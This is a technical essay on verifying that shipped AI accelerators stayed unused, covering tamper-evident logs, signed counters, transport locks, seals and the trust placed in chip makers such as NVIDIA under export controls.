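Here e_i is the content of entry i, and h_i is the hash that the chip stores with it. The formula works like a PCR extension, except that it includes the entry's number and the chain doesn't restart at each boot. Suppose an accelerator's log has 412 entries at dispatch. If someone edits, deletes or moves entry 200, every hash from h_200 on comes out differently.

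Anyone can compute a hash, though, so a cheat could edit entry 200 and recalculate the rest of the chain in a fraction of a second. The new chain would be consistent but would end in a different value. *Post-Quantum-Resilient Audit Evidence for Long-Lived Regulated Systems* (2025) calls this last value the chain tip and treats it as a summary of the entire log, which auditors can compare to check whether they hold the same version. Inspectors who record the 32-byte value h_412 at dispatch can therefore check all 412 entries again at receipt.

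That doesn't protect entries written after dispatch. If someone boots the accelerator on day two and deletes entry 413 before delivery, the remaining 412 entries still produce the h_412 that the inspectors wrote down. Cutting off the end of a log like this is called a truncation attack.

When the inspectors boot the accelerator on day ten, the result depends on where the chip looks up its last entry. If it reads the log file, it finds entry 412 and records the inspectors' boot as entry 413, so the log looks complete. If it keeps the latest number and hash in protected memory, it records the boot as entry 414 and includes h_413 in the calculation. The sender's log then jumps from 412 to 414. The log can therefore stay in ordinary storage, but the chip needs a small memory that nobody can set back to hold one number and one hash, just as it does for a boot count.

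### Keys that the machine destroys

In the 1990s, cryptographers looked for a way to protect logs on a machine that an intruder might later take over. Bellare and Yee gave the first definition of what such a log should guarantee, and Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, built a full system around the same idea. The machine begins with a secret key, A_0, which it shares with a trusted computer elsewhere. It uses the current key to compute a tag for each entry (a message authentication code, or MAC, which nobody can produce without the key). It then hashes the key to get the next one and erases the old one:

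```
tag_j   = MAC(A_j, h_j)
A_{j+1} = H(A_j)
```

An intruder who breaks in after entry 300 finds key A_301. Computing A_300 from it would require reversing the hash, so the intruder cannot forge a tag for any earlier entry. The trusted computer still has A_0 and can derive every key in order. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) lists this as a drawback because checking one late entry requires deriving all the keys before it, but an accelerator with a few hundred boots needs only a few hundred hashes.

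Schneier and Kelsey acknowledged that after a takeover, the machine writes whatever the intruder wants. Cryptography also can't stop anyone from deleting entries. It can only expose the deletion when the machine next contacts the trusted computer. Preventing deletion requires hardware such as a write-once disk or a paper printout.

The shipment is a harder case than their examples, which include an electronic wallet that works correctly until a thief opens it, because the sender of a pallet has owned the servers from the start. If the first key was ever in a server's ordinary memory, the sender could have copied it and used it to compute every later key. To prevent this, the key would have to be generated inside the accelerator and never leave it.

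In the early systems, someone can also remove entries from the end of the log unnoticed. Ma and Tsudik point out in *A New Approach to Secure Logging* that each tag covers only the entries up to its own, and no tag covers the whole file. Schneier and Kelsey's system does let a machine close its log by writing a final entry and destroying the key, after which nobody can shorten the log unnoticed. Inspectors could have each accelerator close its log at dispatch, but this would protect only the entries from before the journey.

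Ma and Tsudik instead have the machine fold each new signature into a single running signature and erase the individual ones. Someone trying to cut off the last entries undetected would need an older version of the running signature, which the machine no longer has. Nitro, the system in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, keeps a similar running tag and occasionally saves a copy to help an auditor find where tampering began. It encrypts the copies because otherwise someone could replace the current tag with an old copy and delete every later entry.

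Nitro's security proof assumes that nobody can recover a value once the machine has overwritten it. That is reasonable if the attacker breaks in after the overwrite, but a sender could save the log, the running tag and the current key at dispatch and restore all three before receipt, the same way it could roll back a poorly protected boot count.

Nitro's measurements show how much entries can cost when they come quickly. Its tests recorded the requests that programs make to the operating system, under seven heavy workloads on a virtual machine with 36 processor cores. Some of the log data never reached storage, simply because the logging software could not keep up:

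| Logging system | Tamper-evident? | Log data lost, lowest to highest of the seven tests |
|---|---|---|
| QuickLog2 | yes | 31% to 98% |
| eAudit | no | 0% to 4.9% |
| Nitro | yes | 0% to 2.2% |

QuickLog2 also used between 16 and 895 percent as much processor time as the workload itself, and Nitro cut that overhead by a factor of 10 to 25 on the same kind of test. A boot log avoids the problem because it might gain only one entry a day. But an agreement should not use the same log to record everything the chip does, because a log that drops entries under load has accidental gaps, and a cheater could hide deliberate ones among them.

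*CUSTOS* (2026), a design for collecting evidence about computer intrusions, describes 1,000 trials of tampering with a chained log of 10,000 entries. The system anchors the log every 1,000 entries by fixing a summary of the log so far. The trials tested whether the next anchor would expose an altered or deleted entry, but the design guarantees detection only of changes made after anchoring, and only while the signing key is safe. On an accelerator that boots once a day, anchoring every 1,000 entries could leave more than two years of boots unprotected. For a dormancy check, the chip has to protect each entry as it writes it.

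### A signed statement of the latest entry

The inspectors need the chip to report its last log entry when they ask. *Attested Append-Only Memory* (Chun, Maniatis and colleagues, 2007) describes a small trusted module that does this for a machine whose owner may be dishonest. Software can use the module to add an entry, look one up, or get the last one, but no command replaces an entry. The module numbers the entries and computes the running hash itself.

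To check the end of the log, a verifier sends a nonce. The module signs a message that contains the nonce, the number and content of its last entry, the running hash, and a label that marks the message as a statement about the end of the log. If the log ended at entry 412 at dispatch, and the accelerator booted once in transit and once in front of the inspectors, the signed number is 414. The sender of the accelerator must supply 414 entries that hash to the signed value. A log without entry 413 fails. The old statement that ends at 412 also fails, because it contains the nonce from dispatch.

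Two of the module's other commands would need restrictions in a boot log. One lets software discard old entries to save space. The module answers later requests for those entries with a signed "forgotten", which reveals the deletion, but the agreement should still forbid discarding anything written since the last inspection. The other command skips ahead to a higher number and continues from a hash that the software supplies. Chun and colleagues point out that two logs can then have the same latest number and hash but different histories. Accelerators don't need to skip numbers, so a boot recorder should not include the command.

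Chun and colleagues compare five ways to build the module, including a separate process, a virtual machine and a dedicated piece of hardware. All five resist an outsider who hacks the server's software, but only tamper-resistant hardware and a separate service run by someone else also resist a dishonest operator. The other three depend on software or a processor that the operator controls. A separate service needs a connection, so tamper-resistant hardware is the only option for a crate on a truck.

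### Signatures that cover an interval

*TrInc* (Levin, Douceur and colleagues, 2009) reduces the trusted hardware to little more than a signing key and a counter that never goes down. The log itself sits in ordinary storage. To record an entry, software gives the hardware a hash of the entry and a new, higher counter value. The hardware signs the old value, the new value and the hash together, and raises the counter. Each signature covers every number above the old value, up to and including the new one. The next signature starts where the last one ended, so no two signatures cover the same number.

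Software can also request a signature that shows the counter's current value without changing it, with the verifier's nonce in place of an entry. Levin (2009) gave an example of both kinds of signature in a talk on the design. A signature over 34, 36 and some data shows that no entry has, or ever will have, the number 35. A signature over 36, 36 and a nonce shows that no entry has a number above 36 yet.

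Suppose that every start of the accelerator raises such a counter by one. The inspectors would collect three signed statements:

```
dispatch:          <412, 412, nonce A>
watched boot:      <412, 413, boot entry>
receipt:           <413, 413, nonce B>
```

The dispatch reading is 412 and the receipt reading is 413, so exactly one number lies between them, and it belongs to the boot that the inspectors watched. There is no number left for another entry. A covert boot would use one up:

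| What happened in transit | Signed intervals that the sender can show | Reading at receipt |
|---|---|---|
| No boot | 412 to 413 (the watched boot) | 413 |
| One covert boot, all entries handed over | 412 to 413 (the covert boot), 413 to 414 (the watched boot) | 414 |
| One covert boot, its entry deleted | 413 to 414 (the watched boot) | 414 |

In the last row, the sender has no entry to show for number 413. A plain boot count would also have read 414, so the interval signatures don't detect any boots that the count misses. They do stop the sender from changing what an entry records. If the chip signed entry 413 as a five-day session, the sender can't obtain a second signature that describes it as a five-second test.

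Levin and colleagues also dealt with some tricks that a boot recorder would face. The module stores a new signature before it raises the counter, so a cheat might cut the power between the two steps to try to use the same number twice. At every start, the module therefore deletes any stored signature whose number is above the counter. Honest users can retrieve the last few signatures, perhaps ten, from the module if they lose their own copy in a power failure. Deleting the counter and creating a new one doesn't help a cheat either, because the module never reuses a counter's identity.

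The hardware can be small. Levin and colleagues prove that a module that signs n different statements needs at least log2(n) bits of memory. With less, it would have to be in the same state twice, and a user could get it to sign two conflicting statements from that state. A counter for three years of daily boots needs only 11 bits if the chip can rewrite it and nobody else can. Counting the same boots with one-way fuses would take about 1,100 fuses.

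Signing is slow on cheap hardware but fast enough here. A 2009 smartcard took 230 milliseconds to sign when it raised the counter and 198 when it only reported the counter's value. At 198 milliseconds each, the inspectors could read the counters on all thirty-two accelerators one after another in under seven seconds.

### Witnesses outside the chip

These methods all fail if the sender can restore the chip's protected memory to an earlier state. Copies of signed statements held by someone else can expose such a reset, just as readings taken at dispatch and at a customs check can expose a reset boot count.

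With a simple chain, an auditor who holds an old hash has to read every entry added since then to check that the new hash continues the same log, which is a lot of work when there are many entries. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) reduces this work by arranging the entries as a Merkle tree. The hashes of the entries form the bottom row, each hash above them combines two from the row below, and the single hash at the top summarizes the whole log.

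Suppose the log had three entries when the auditor last looked and has seven now. The owner of the log sends five hashes: one that covers entries 1 and 2 together, one each for entries 3 and 4, one that covers entries 5 and 6 together, and one for entry 7. The auditor combines the first two hashes to get the old top value, and all five to get the new one. If both results match the signed statements, the first three entries have not changed. This reduces the data only slightly for seven entries, but the reduction grows quickly with the size of the log. Proving that a particular entry is in a log of 80 million takes about 3 kilobytes with a tree, while a simple chain might need 800 megabytes.

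A Merkle tree is unnecessary for a pallet of chips with a few hundred boots each, but a treaty body that registers every chip and adds an entry for each inspection and transfer might well need one.

Crosby and Wallach treat the owner of the log as completely untrustworthy. A dishonest owner can keep two versions of the log and show a different one to each auditor, and each version will pass its own checks. Their system therefore works only if auditors compare what they hold, and at least one honest auditor must see statements from the others. Certificate Transparency puts this into practice on the web with public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, so that anyone can look for a certificate that should not exist. *Auditable logs?* (Nordberg, 2014) notes that it uses the trees from Crosby and Wallach's paper.

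*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a paper on records of what AI agents have done, warns that such systems rely on a designated log or authority. For example, Amazon's cloud service has integrity checks on its logs, but they require trust in Amazon and so don't help a customer in a dispute with the company. Two rival governments could avoid choosing an authority by each keeping a full set of signed statements. *Authenticated Append-only Skip Lists* (Maniatis and Baker, 2003) presents a log designed for parties in roughly this position. The log's keeper publishes a short digest to the others, which commits the keeper to the content and order of the entries.

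A chip can't send anything to a witness while it has no network connection, but it can use witnesses before and after the journey. Schneier and Kelsey describe one version of their system that uses only couriers and another in which someone reads about 22 digits over the telephone. Inspectors at dispatch could send their readings ahead in the same way, so that the sender couldn't tamper with the list on the truck. Schneier and Kelsey also suggest that machines record each other's latest hashes in their own logs. If the thirty-two accelerators did this just before shutdown, anyone who wanted to rewrite one chip's history from before dispatch would have to rewrite the others' histories as well.

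Neither method covers the ten days on the road. A dormant chip is off and sends nothing, but a chip in secret use can also send nothing, so something else has to stay on while the accelerator is off.

### A record every ten minutes

The IAEA's nuclear inspectors use a device of this kind, an electronic seal that shows whether anyone has opened a container while they were away. The battery-powered seal sends light through a fiber-optic cable that runs through the container's lid and body and back into the seal. If someone cuts or unplugs the cable, the seal stores the date and time. Some models also send regular state-of-health messages by radio, which report that the seal is working and its battery has charge. If those messages stop, the inspectors know that something is wrong. With a seal that reported only openings, inspectors who received no message couldn't tell whether the container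 was still closed or the seal had failed.

An accelerator could have a small recorder built on the same principle, with its own battery, a clock, a signing key and a sensor on the accelerator's power supply. Every ten minutes it would add a numbered record to a hash chain, with the time, the state of its battery, and whether the accelerator had received power since the last record. That last item matters because a recorder which only checked the power once every ten minutes would miss a nine-minute session. Ten days contain 1,440 such intervals:

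```
6 records per hour × 24 hours × 10 days = 1,440 records
```

When a recorder writes entries at a fixed rate, inspectors can use their own calendar to work out how many there should be, which they can't do for a boot log. Ma and Tsudik mention that such entries would let a distant verifier detect a shortened log, but reject them for general use because most computers log events as they happen and regular entries would waste their resources. That objection doesn't apply to a recorder in a crate, because logging is its only task.

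At 100 bytes per record, ten days of records take up only 144 kilobytes. Signing every record at the speed of the 2009 smartcard would take only about five and a half minutes. The recorder could also sign just once, at receipt, if it kept its latest number and hash in protected memory.

Suppose the cheat unloads the pallet on day two and trains on the accelerators for five days. If the recorder keeps running, about 720 of its records show that the accelerator had power. If the cheat disconnects the recorder's battery for those five days, the chain has only about 720 records when the inspectors expect 1,440. The numbering might continue without a jump, from 200 to 201, but the total would be too low. To make up the missing records, the cheat would have to run the recorder at twice its normal speed for the other five days. Ordinary clock errors are far smaller than that, but the cheat might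 be able to do it if the clock signal came from an accessible part of the board. The clock therefore has to be inside the protected enclosure with the key.

The weak point is that the recorder can be separated from the accelerator. A recorder in the server, like the server's TPM, would miss everything that happened to a board after someone took it out. A recorder on the accelerator board would stay with the board, but a skilled repair shop can move the chip to another board, and the recorder would keep recording that the old board had no power. Putting the recorder inside the chip's package prevents this but requires the manufacturer to redesign the product.

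Until then, inspectors could put an ordinary electronic seal on the crate. This needs no cooperation from the chip maker and works with existing accelerators. The seal shows only whether anyone opened the crate, but that is closely linked to whether anyone used the chips. Thirty-two H100s at full power give off about 22 kilowatts of heat, so nobody could train on them inside a closed crate without large holes for power and cooling. Inspectors would have to look for such holes and check that the sender had not fitted a false panel before the seal went on.

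Some recorders will arrive with records missing, because batteries go flat in cold warehouses, rough handling breaks cables, and firmware has bugs. As with other logs, a gap means that the chip's dormancy is unconfirmed for that period, not that the chip ran. Nuclear inspectors treat an unreadable seal on a container the same way, and respond by checking the contents again. An accelerator can't be rechecked in this way, because it looks the same whether or not it has done five days of work.

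A gap matters more the longer it is and the more chips it affects. One missing record leaves twenty minutes uncovered, between the records on either side. For the pallet, that is about 11 chip-hours, which the verifier can add to the sender's account. If all the recorders in a shipment of 10,000 H100s missed the same record, the gap would be about 3,300 chip-hours. By Scher and colleagues' figures, an H100 cluster needs only about 2,800 chip-hours to reach the level at which their draft treaty requires approval for a training run.

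However, nobody could unpack, connect, use and repack 10,000 accelerators in twenty minutes, so a fault in the recorders' software would be a much better explanation. The inspectors should be more concerned about a two-day gap in a single truck, even though it holds far fewer chips, because two days is long enough to set up the servers and use them.

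## Could a chip be shipped in a locked state that any use would change?

Unlike a recorder that writes a record every ten minutes, a transport lock would not need a battery that lasts the whole journey. The inspectors would lock each chip at dispatch. Anyone who wanted to use the chip would first have to unlock it, which the inspectors could detect at receipt. Thales already ships its Luna 7 hardware security modules, which store secret keys, in roughly this way.

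### Two strings and a hidden nonce

Thales' *Secure Transport Mode* describes the procedure. When someone turns the mode on, the module generates a random string of 16 characters. It also collects information about its own state, which includes its firmware, configuration and keys, and generates a nonce that never leaves the module. It combines the three into a verification string:

```
verification string = f(random string, internal state, secret nonce)
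```

The module displays both strings and then allows only a few operations. The sender passes the strings to the recipient by a separate route. When the module arrives, the recipient powers it up and types in the random string. The module repeats the calculation with its current state and displays the result, which the recipient compares by eye with the verification string. According to Thales, a match means the module "has not been used or otherwise altered" since the mode was enabled.

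Because the nonce is secret, no one can work out the correct verification string outside the module, even with full knowledge of its settings. Unlocking the module, using it and locking it again is also detectable, because relocking generates a new nonce and therefore a new verification string.

A match does not show that the module stayed off. The recipient has to switch it on to compare the strings, so a start alone presumably leaves the string unchanged. Thales can tolerate that because a locked module does very little. If an accelerator could train a model while locked, a match would not be evidence that it had stayed dormant.

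### When the strings don't match

One failed login by the Security Officer, the module's chief administrator, changes the string because the module's state includes a count of failed attempts. Modules already in use require this login before the check, so a recipient can spoil the evidence by mistyping a password.

The string also changes if a module with activated partitions, the compartments for different users' keys, goes without power for more than two hours, because the partitions then deactivate. On a ten-day journey, this would happen to every module whose sender forgot to deactivate the partitions first. A module that already had an active tamper alarm when it was locked will also fail the comparison.

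After a mismatch, the recipient doesn't know which part of the state changed, when it changed or how often. Thales advises customers to review the logs before assuming an attack. If they think the cause was harmless, they can release their module from the mode and use it, either as it is or after resetting it to factory settings. A reset is enough for a customer, who only needs the module to be clean from then on. An inspector who reset an accelerator would still not know what it had done for ten days, and might have erased the evidence.

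False alarms also add up across a shipment. The IAEA's glossary of safeguards terms classes the checking of a seal as a yes-or-no test, and gives 1 percent as an example of a suitably small false-alarm probability in nuclear accounting. If each of the pallet's thirty-two accelerators had a lock with that rate, and the faults were independent, more than a quarter of honest pallets would arrive with at least one mismatch:

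```
1 − 0.99^32 = 0.275
```

An accelerator's lock should therefore cover only things that cannot change while the chip is dormant, which excludes login counters and settings that expire.

### What an accelerator would need

The accelerator would have to store its lock status, the public key it uses to check unlock requests, and a count of how many times anyone has locked or unlocked it, all in memory that nobody can restore from an old copy. It would not need the strings, because it can use its signing key to sign its lock status together with a new nonce from the inspectors.

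Inspectors need to power up the chip to read that status, so the chip would start in two stages. At first, only its small security processor would start, and it would answer requests for a report while the compute units stayed off. Starting the compute units would require an authorized unlock, which would burn a fuse. As with mandatory recording, the fuse would have to burn before the units start.

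OpenTitan is an open-source design for a security chip. Its *Theory of Operation* explains that each unlocking attempt that needs a secret token raises a permanent counter before the chip checks the token. After a total of 24 state changes and attempts, the chip rejects any more and stays in its current state.

The lock also has to hold in the manufacturer's repair and debugging modes, and the owner must not be able to install firmware that predates the lock. The check is safest in hardware or read-only code.

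Who should hold the unlock key depends on what the lock is for. If it only needs to detect use, the sender could hold the key, because unlocking the chip in transit would leave a burned fuse. If it needs to prevent use, the sender must not have the key. An older Luna design, described in Thales' *MTK and SRK*, suggests a way to arrange this. The module cannot read its own contents until someone returns a piece of its master key that travels separately on a small physical device. The owner can also divide that piece among several holders, so that a set number of them have to cooperate. Two governments could each hold a part, so that neither could start the accelerators alone.

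However, a Luna owner who loses the only copy of the key has to send the module back for remanufacture, and a government would hesitate to take that risk with 10,000 accelerators.

### Locks that already exist

Several products have part of such a lock, but none of them has all of it.

| Lock | What it stops | Who can lift it | Why it falls short for accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure Transport Mode on a Luna 7 | most operations | the Security Officer, or anyone if the module is new | exists on security modules only |
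| OpenTitan's locked test states | all code | whoever holds the unlock token | ends before the chip enters normal use |
| Device Ownership Transfer | firmware that the owner has not signed | the owner, or the manufacturer by an override | the owner's own firmware can still compute |
| Server Configuration Lock | an ordinary start-up | whoever has the password | stays with the server |

OpenTitan's *Device Life Cycle* says that the locked test states are meant to protect chips in transit, which here means between the factory and later stages of manufacturing. The chip stores its state in one-time-programmable memory, so it can never go back to an earlier one. Any accelerator from a data center would already have entered its production state and so could not be put back into a locked test state.

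Server Configuration Lock comes closest to covering the whole pallet. Hitachi Vantara's *Hitachi Advanced Server HA800 G6 Series Compute Security Reference Guide* (2025) describes servers that leave the factory marked as in transit and require a password at first boot. The server also stores a fingerprint of its processors, memory, plug-in cards and firmware, and raises an alert at start-up if any of them has changed. HPE's servers have a similar feature, and its *Configuring server lock settings* lists a menu option for preparing a system for transport. If someone took the accelerators out, used them elsewhere and put them back, the fingerprint would still match, but a switch in the chassis would record the lid being opened, even with the server off.

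Device Ownership Transfer is the most promising of the four because its designers intended it for data-center devices. Hillier and Zhang, two NVIDIA engineers, wrote the specification for the Open Compute Project. An owner installs a key in the device, which then runs only firmware that the owner has signed. A second key locks the first in place, and to unlock the device, the owner signs a challenge from it. Hillier and Zhang suggest the locked state for companies that ship systems into potentially hostile locations.

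An inspectorate could lock the accelerators by becoming their temporary owner. It would install its own key at dispatch and sign only one program, supplied by the manufacturer, that answers requests for reports and never starts the compute units. It would unlock the chips on arrival, and after the next power cycle they would accept the manufacturer's normal firmware again, leaving the inspectorate with no control over them.

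CHIPS Alliance is adding Device Ownership Transfer to Caliptra, its open-source root of trust. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Integrator's Guide*, each locking and each unlocking burns one fuse, so an odd number of burned fuses means that the device is locked. Suppose that the inspectors lock an accelerator at dispatch and its total is 5. A thief with a stolen copy of their key unlocks it, trains a model and locks it again with the same key:

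```
dispatch:          5  (locked)
covert unlock:     6  (unlocked)
covert relock:     7  (locked)
```

At receipt the accelerator is locked with the right key, and only the total number of burned fuses shows what happened. Hillier and Zhang recommend that attestation reports include the lock status and the keys, but their list does not include the fuse count, so an agreement would have to add it. The manufacturer's emergency override also burns a fuse, so it leaves a trace.

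Fuses are impractical for counting boots, but they suit a lock because it rarely changes state. CHIPS Alliance recommends at least 64 fuses, enough for 32 shipments, and its reference design has 256.

The specification lets the owner choose either a random nonce or a fixed value as the unlock challenge. This choice would matter to an inspectorate because, with a fixed value, someone could save one unlock signature and reuse it on a later journey. Hillier and Zhang also leave physical attacks out of their threat model, so each chip maker would have to show separately that its fuses and keys resist them.

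### A yes or no against a number

Inspectors can subtract declared boots, such as a customs check, from a boot count, but they can't do the same with a mismatched string, because a customs check, a covert run and both together all produce the same result. If customs officers need to start the accelerators on the way, someone has to lock the chips again and send the new details ahead.

A boot count cannot reveal that an accelerator was left running after the reading at dispatch. A lock solves this problem because a locked accelerator can sign a report that its compute units are off. Inspectors then don't have to watch anyone unplug it, but they do have to trust the firmware that produces the report.

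### The bag and the two emails

The verification string covers the module's internal state. Someone who opened the case and attached a device to the wiring might not change that state, so Thales also ships each module in a numbered tamper-evident bag. Thales emails the customer the serial numbers of the module and its bag, and sends the module's serial number and the two strings in a separate email. Keyfactor's *Secure Transport Mode (STM)* describes the same two emails for appliances that contain Luna modules.

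If these details came in the box, an attacker could swap the module for a replica programmed to display the expected string, then put it in a new bag with a new slip of paper. When the details are sent separately, the attacker needs unobserved access to the module while holding both strings. The emails also let customers detect a replacement bag. Thales' *Verifying the Integrity of Your Shipment* tells customers to contact support if a listed bag is missing or an unlisted one arrives.

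Thales designed this to stop a stranger from tampering with the module in transit, and its customers trust the company that locks the module and seals the bag. Under a treaty, the suspect is the sender, who could pack the chips, keep a second bag with the same number, and reseal the chips in it after a covert run. The inspectors would therefore have to lock the chips themselves, apply seals from their own stock, and send the seal numbers to their colleagues without going through the sender.

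The seal can also help to explain a mismatch, and the lock can do the same for a broken seal:

| | Seal intact | Seal broken |
|---|---|---|
| **Lock unchanged** | strong evidence of dormancy | probably an inspection or rough handling |
| **Lock changed** | probably a fault in the lock | dormancy not shown |

In the lower left case, the inspectors would check for holes in the packaging before they blamed the lock.

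### When one failure defeats both

Two checks are worth much more than one only if they fail for different reasons. The chance that a covert run gets past both is:

```
P(both miss) = P(seal misses) × P(lock misses | seal misses)
```

If the seal and the lock each miss 10 percent of covert runs and their failures are independent, together they miss 1 percent. If whatever defeats the seal also defeats the lock, together they miss 10 percent, the same as either would alone.

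If the same inspector applies the seals and holds the unlock keys, one bribe would be enough to defeat both protections. If the expected seal numbers and fuse totals are stored in one database, an intruder could change both. Assigning the seals and keys to different people and storing the two lists separately would fix these weaknesses at little expense.

A seal can be linked to a chip by storing the seal's number in the chip. Coinkite, which makes devices that store bitcoin keys, records each bag's number in a secure part of the device's memory, according to its *Physical Security Notes*. Someone who replaces the bag then needs another with the same number. But anyone who can write to that memory can enter a new bag's number, and the device's record will then match the false seal. Inspectors should keep their own list of seal numbers even if the chips store them too.

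Some seals are also better than printed bags. Coinkite itself cautions that people can get past plastic bags with sharp knives or a heat press. bunnie studios' *Evaluating Precursor's Hardware Security* describes seals with a random pattern that is hard to copy, such as glitter in nail polish painted over a seam. Inspectors could photograph the pattern at dispatch and compare it at receipt, without relying on the chip maker. Coinkite's *Supply Chain Trust Minimized* suggests a snap-off tab that blocks the device's USB port, so that nobody can use the device without breaking the tab. A similar cap over an accelerator's power connector would be a crude transport lock for chips that have no electronic one, provided nobody could reach the contacts another way.

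It is harder to make the two checks require different skills than to give them separate keys or lists. A warehouse thief might reseal a bag but could not alter a fuse, so the checks are close to independent against a thief. A state with a laboratory that can rework a chip's fuses could probably also copy a seal, and the true figure against such a state would be nearer 10 percent than 1 percent.

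## Whose keys and firmware would rival states have to trust?

A state can hide an AI run without a laboratory that can rework fuses if the chip's manufacturer helps. Inspectors receive boot counts, fuse totals and lock status in a signed report. The signature is good evidence only if nobody outside the chip has its private key and the firmware reports those values accurately. Inspectors on a receiving dock can check neither condition, so a rival government will want to know who installed the key and the firmware.

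### One company at every link

For the pallet's H100s, the answer is NVIDIA every time. It does five jobs that a signed report depends on:

| NVIDIA's task | What the inspectors take on trust | What could follow if NVIDIA cheated or a thief got in |
|---|---|---|
| Installing the identity key | no copy exists outside the chip | a computer anywhere could sign reports in the chip's name |
| Signing the firmware | the firmware reports what happened | the chip would accept firmware that leaves boots out of the count |
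| Publishing reference values | the listed hashes belong to honest firmware | doctored firmware would pass, or honest firmware would fail |
| Issuing certificates | each certificate belongs to a real GPU | a dummy could pass for an accelerator |
| Revoking certificates | NVIDIA revokes a certificate only when its key is unsafe, and always does so | a stolen key would go on working, or a healthy chip would fail |

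If different parties did these jobs, they would check one another. Inspectors who suspect doctored firmware would compare its hash with the reference values, but NVIDIA writes those too. Outsiders also cannot confirm NVIDIA's statement that it destroyed its copies of the identity keys, because copying a number leaves no mark on the original.

Inspectors would still depend on NVIDIA after the sale because they need to check whether a chip's certificates have been revoked. They can store certificates and reference values in advance, but revocation data has to be recent. If US sanctions barred NVIDIA from dealing with a country, inspectors there could lose access to that data. A government with influence over the company could also get it to revoke a shipment's certificates the day before an inspection, and compliant chips would then fail. If both sides kept dated copies of NVIDIA's revocation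 responses, they could at least see when a response changed.

### How American chip tracking uses attestation

The same chain is now used for export enforcement. On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that mostly rent out GPUs to AI developers) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence service. With it, a neocloud can show which GPUs it holds, and where, when it is audited by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the arm of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls. NVIDIA says the service covers more than 100,000 GPUs. It was largely optional before the announcement, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*.

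Fleet Intelligence uses a small program, called an agent, that the customer installs on each server. NVIDIA says that once a day or on request, the agent gets a signed report from the GPU and sends it to NVIDIA's attestation service, which returns a pass or a fail. The service checks location using response times, which are about as accurate as guessing a computer's location from its internet address, according to PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*.

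The service also graphs past power consumption and downtime, but it receives data only while a server is running the agent and has a connection. If someone unloaded the pallet on day two and trained on the accelerators without the agent, the graph would show ten days of downtime, the same as for a sealed crate. The signed integrity check is also available only for Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, so the pallet's H100s would get health monitoring without it.

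New US export rules give companies a reason to accept this kind of monitoring. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. A sales executive at one NVIDIA partner told Martin the firm would adopt Fleet Intelligence if promising to do so helped its customers get approval.

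The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would legally require some form of tracking. Congress had not passed it by early December. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reports that bills requiring location trackers on some chips might go into the annual defense bill, which the president would find hard to veto. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), by a blogger who admits to having no legal experience, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. It would require exported chips to have, within a year of enactment, a "chip security mechanism" that allows reliable checks on whether anyone has illegally diverted them.

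That mechanism need not involve a signed report. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists site inspections, location signals and "company attestations" among the options. The last appears to mean a company's written declaration rather than remote attestation. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, who cosponsors the bill, says NVIDIA's representatives said privately, but never in writing, that the company could do the tracking.

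A dormancy agreement could usefully borrow the bill's requirement that companies notify BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has *not* been diverted. For a shipment, the equivalent would be a duty to report every accelerator whose boot count nobody could read, whether or not anyone suspected use. The rest of the bill does little for dormancy because it concerns a chip's location, and an accelerator can train a model for five of the ten days without leaving a permitted country.

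### The same signature, read by two governments

NVIDIA's November statement also announced a vice president for global intelligence, who will report to the chief executive. The vice president will lead a team with previous government experience that will work with the intelligence and national security community. That may reassure an American official, but it could give a Chinese official a reason to doubt any NVIDIA signature that clears an American sender.

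How much a verifier can trust a signature therefore depends on who ships the chips. If a Chinese operator ships H100s to American inspectors, NVIDIA has no obvious reason to help the operator hide a boot, so the inspectors can take the attestation report seriously. The operator, though, has to worry that NVIDIA might publish reference values that make compliant chips fail. If an American operator ships the same H100s to a site with Chinese inspectors, the operator and NVIDIA answer to the same government, and NVIDIA could help hide a run which that government approved.

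Chips made in China raise the same problem in reverse. Even if Huawei's Ascend accelerators had a signed boot count, American inspectors would have to trust Huawei with all five jobs in the table, including for shipments whose sender might be acting on Beijing's orders. The two governments could agree to accept each other's signatures. That would be fair, but it would not make either side's evidence more reliable, since each could still cheat on its own shipments.

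Here is how much this doubt costs, with invented figures. Let c be the chance that a sender who runs the chips covertly has the manufacturer's help, which always produces a clean report. Let m be the chance that the recorder misses the run without any help:

```
P(clean report | ran) = c + (1 − c) × m
```

In this example, the verifier thinks covert use and dormancy are equally likely before reading the report. The recorder is a good one that misses 2 percent of covert runs. As before, 99 percent of dormant chips give a clean report.

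| Chance that a cheat has the manufacturer's help | Covert runs that give a clean report | Chance of covert use after a clean report |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 2% |
| 10% | 11.8% | 11% |
| 50% | 51% | 34% |

In the middle row, a recorder that never missed a boot would lower the final figure only from 11 to about 9 percent. Better engineering on the chip therefore helps very little once a verifier has even a modest doubt about the manufacturer.

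NVIDIA sells worldwide, and being caught forging reports could ruin it, which gives it some reason not to. But this risk deters forgery only if there is a fair chance of discovery, and a copied key leaves nothing to discover. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya considers it unlikely that states will trust commercial vendors to resist foreign governments, "let alone their own". Cankaya plans for the worst case on both sides, in which a government and all its domestic companies work together.

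The vendor may also not know enough. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) describes how senators pressed NVIDIA's chief executive in December on how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, a Singapore company at the center of the smuggling allegations, and did not get a figure. Whatever the investigation finds, McGuire thinks the hearings showed the risk of leaving export enforcement to private companies. A treaty based on NVIDIA's records would take on some of that risk.

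### When a key gets out

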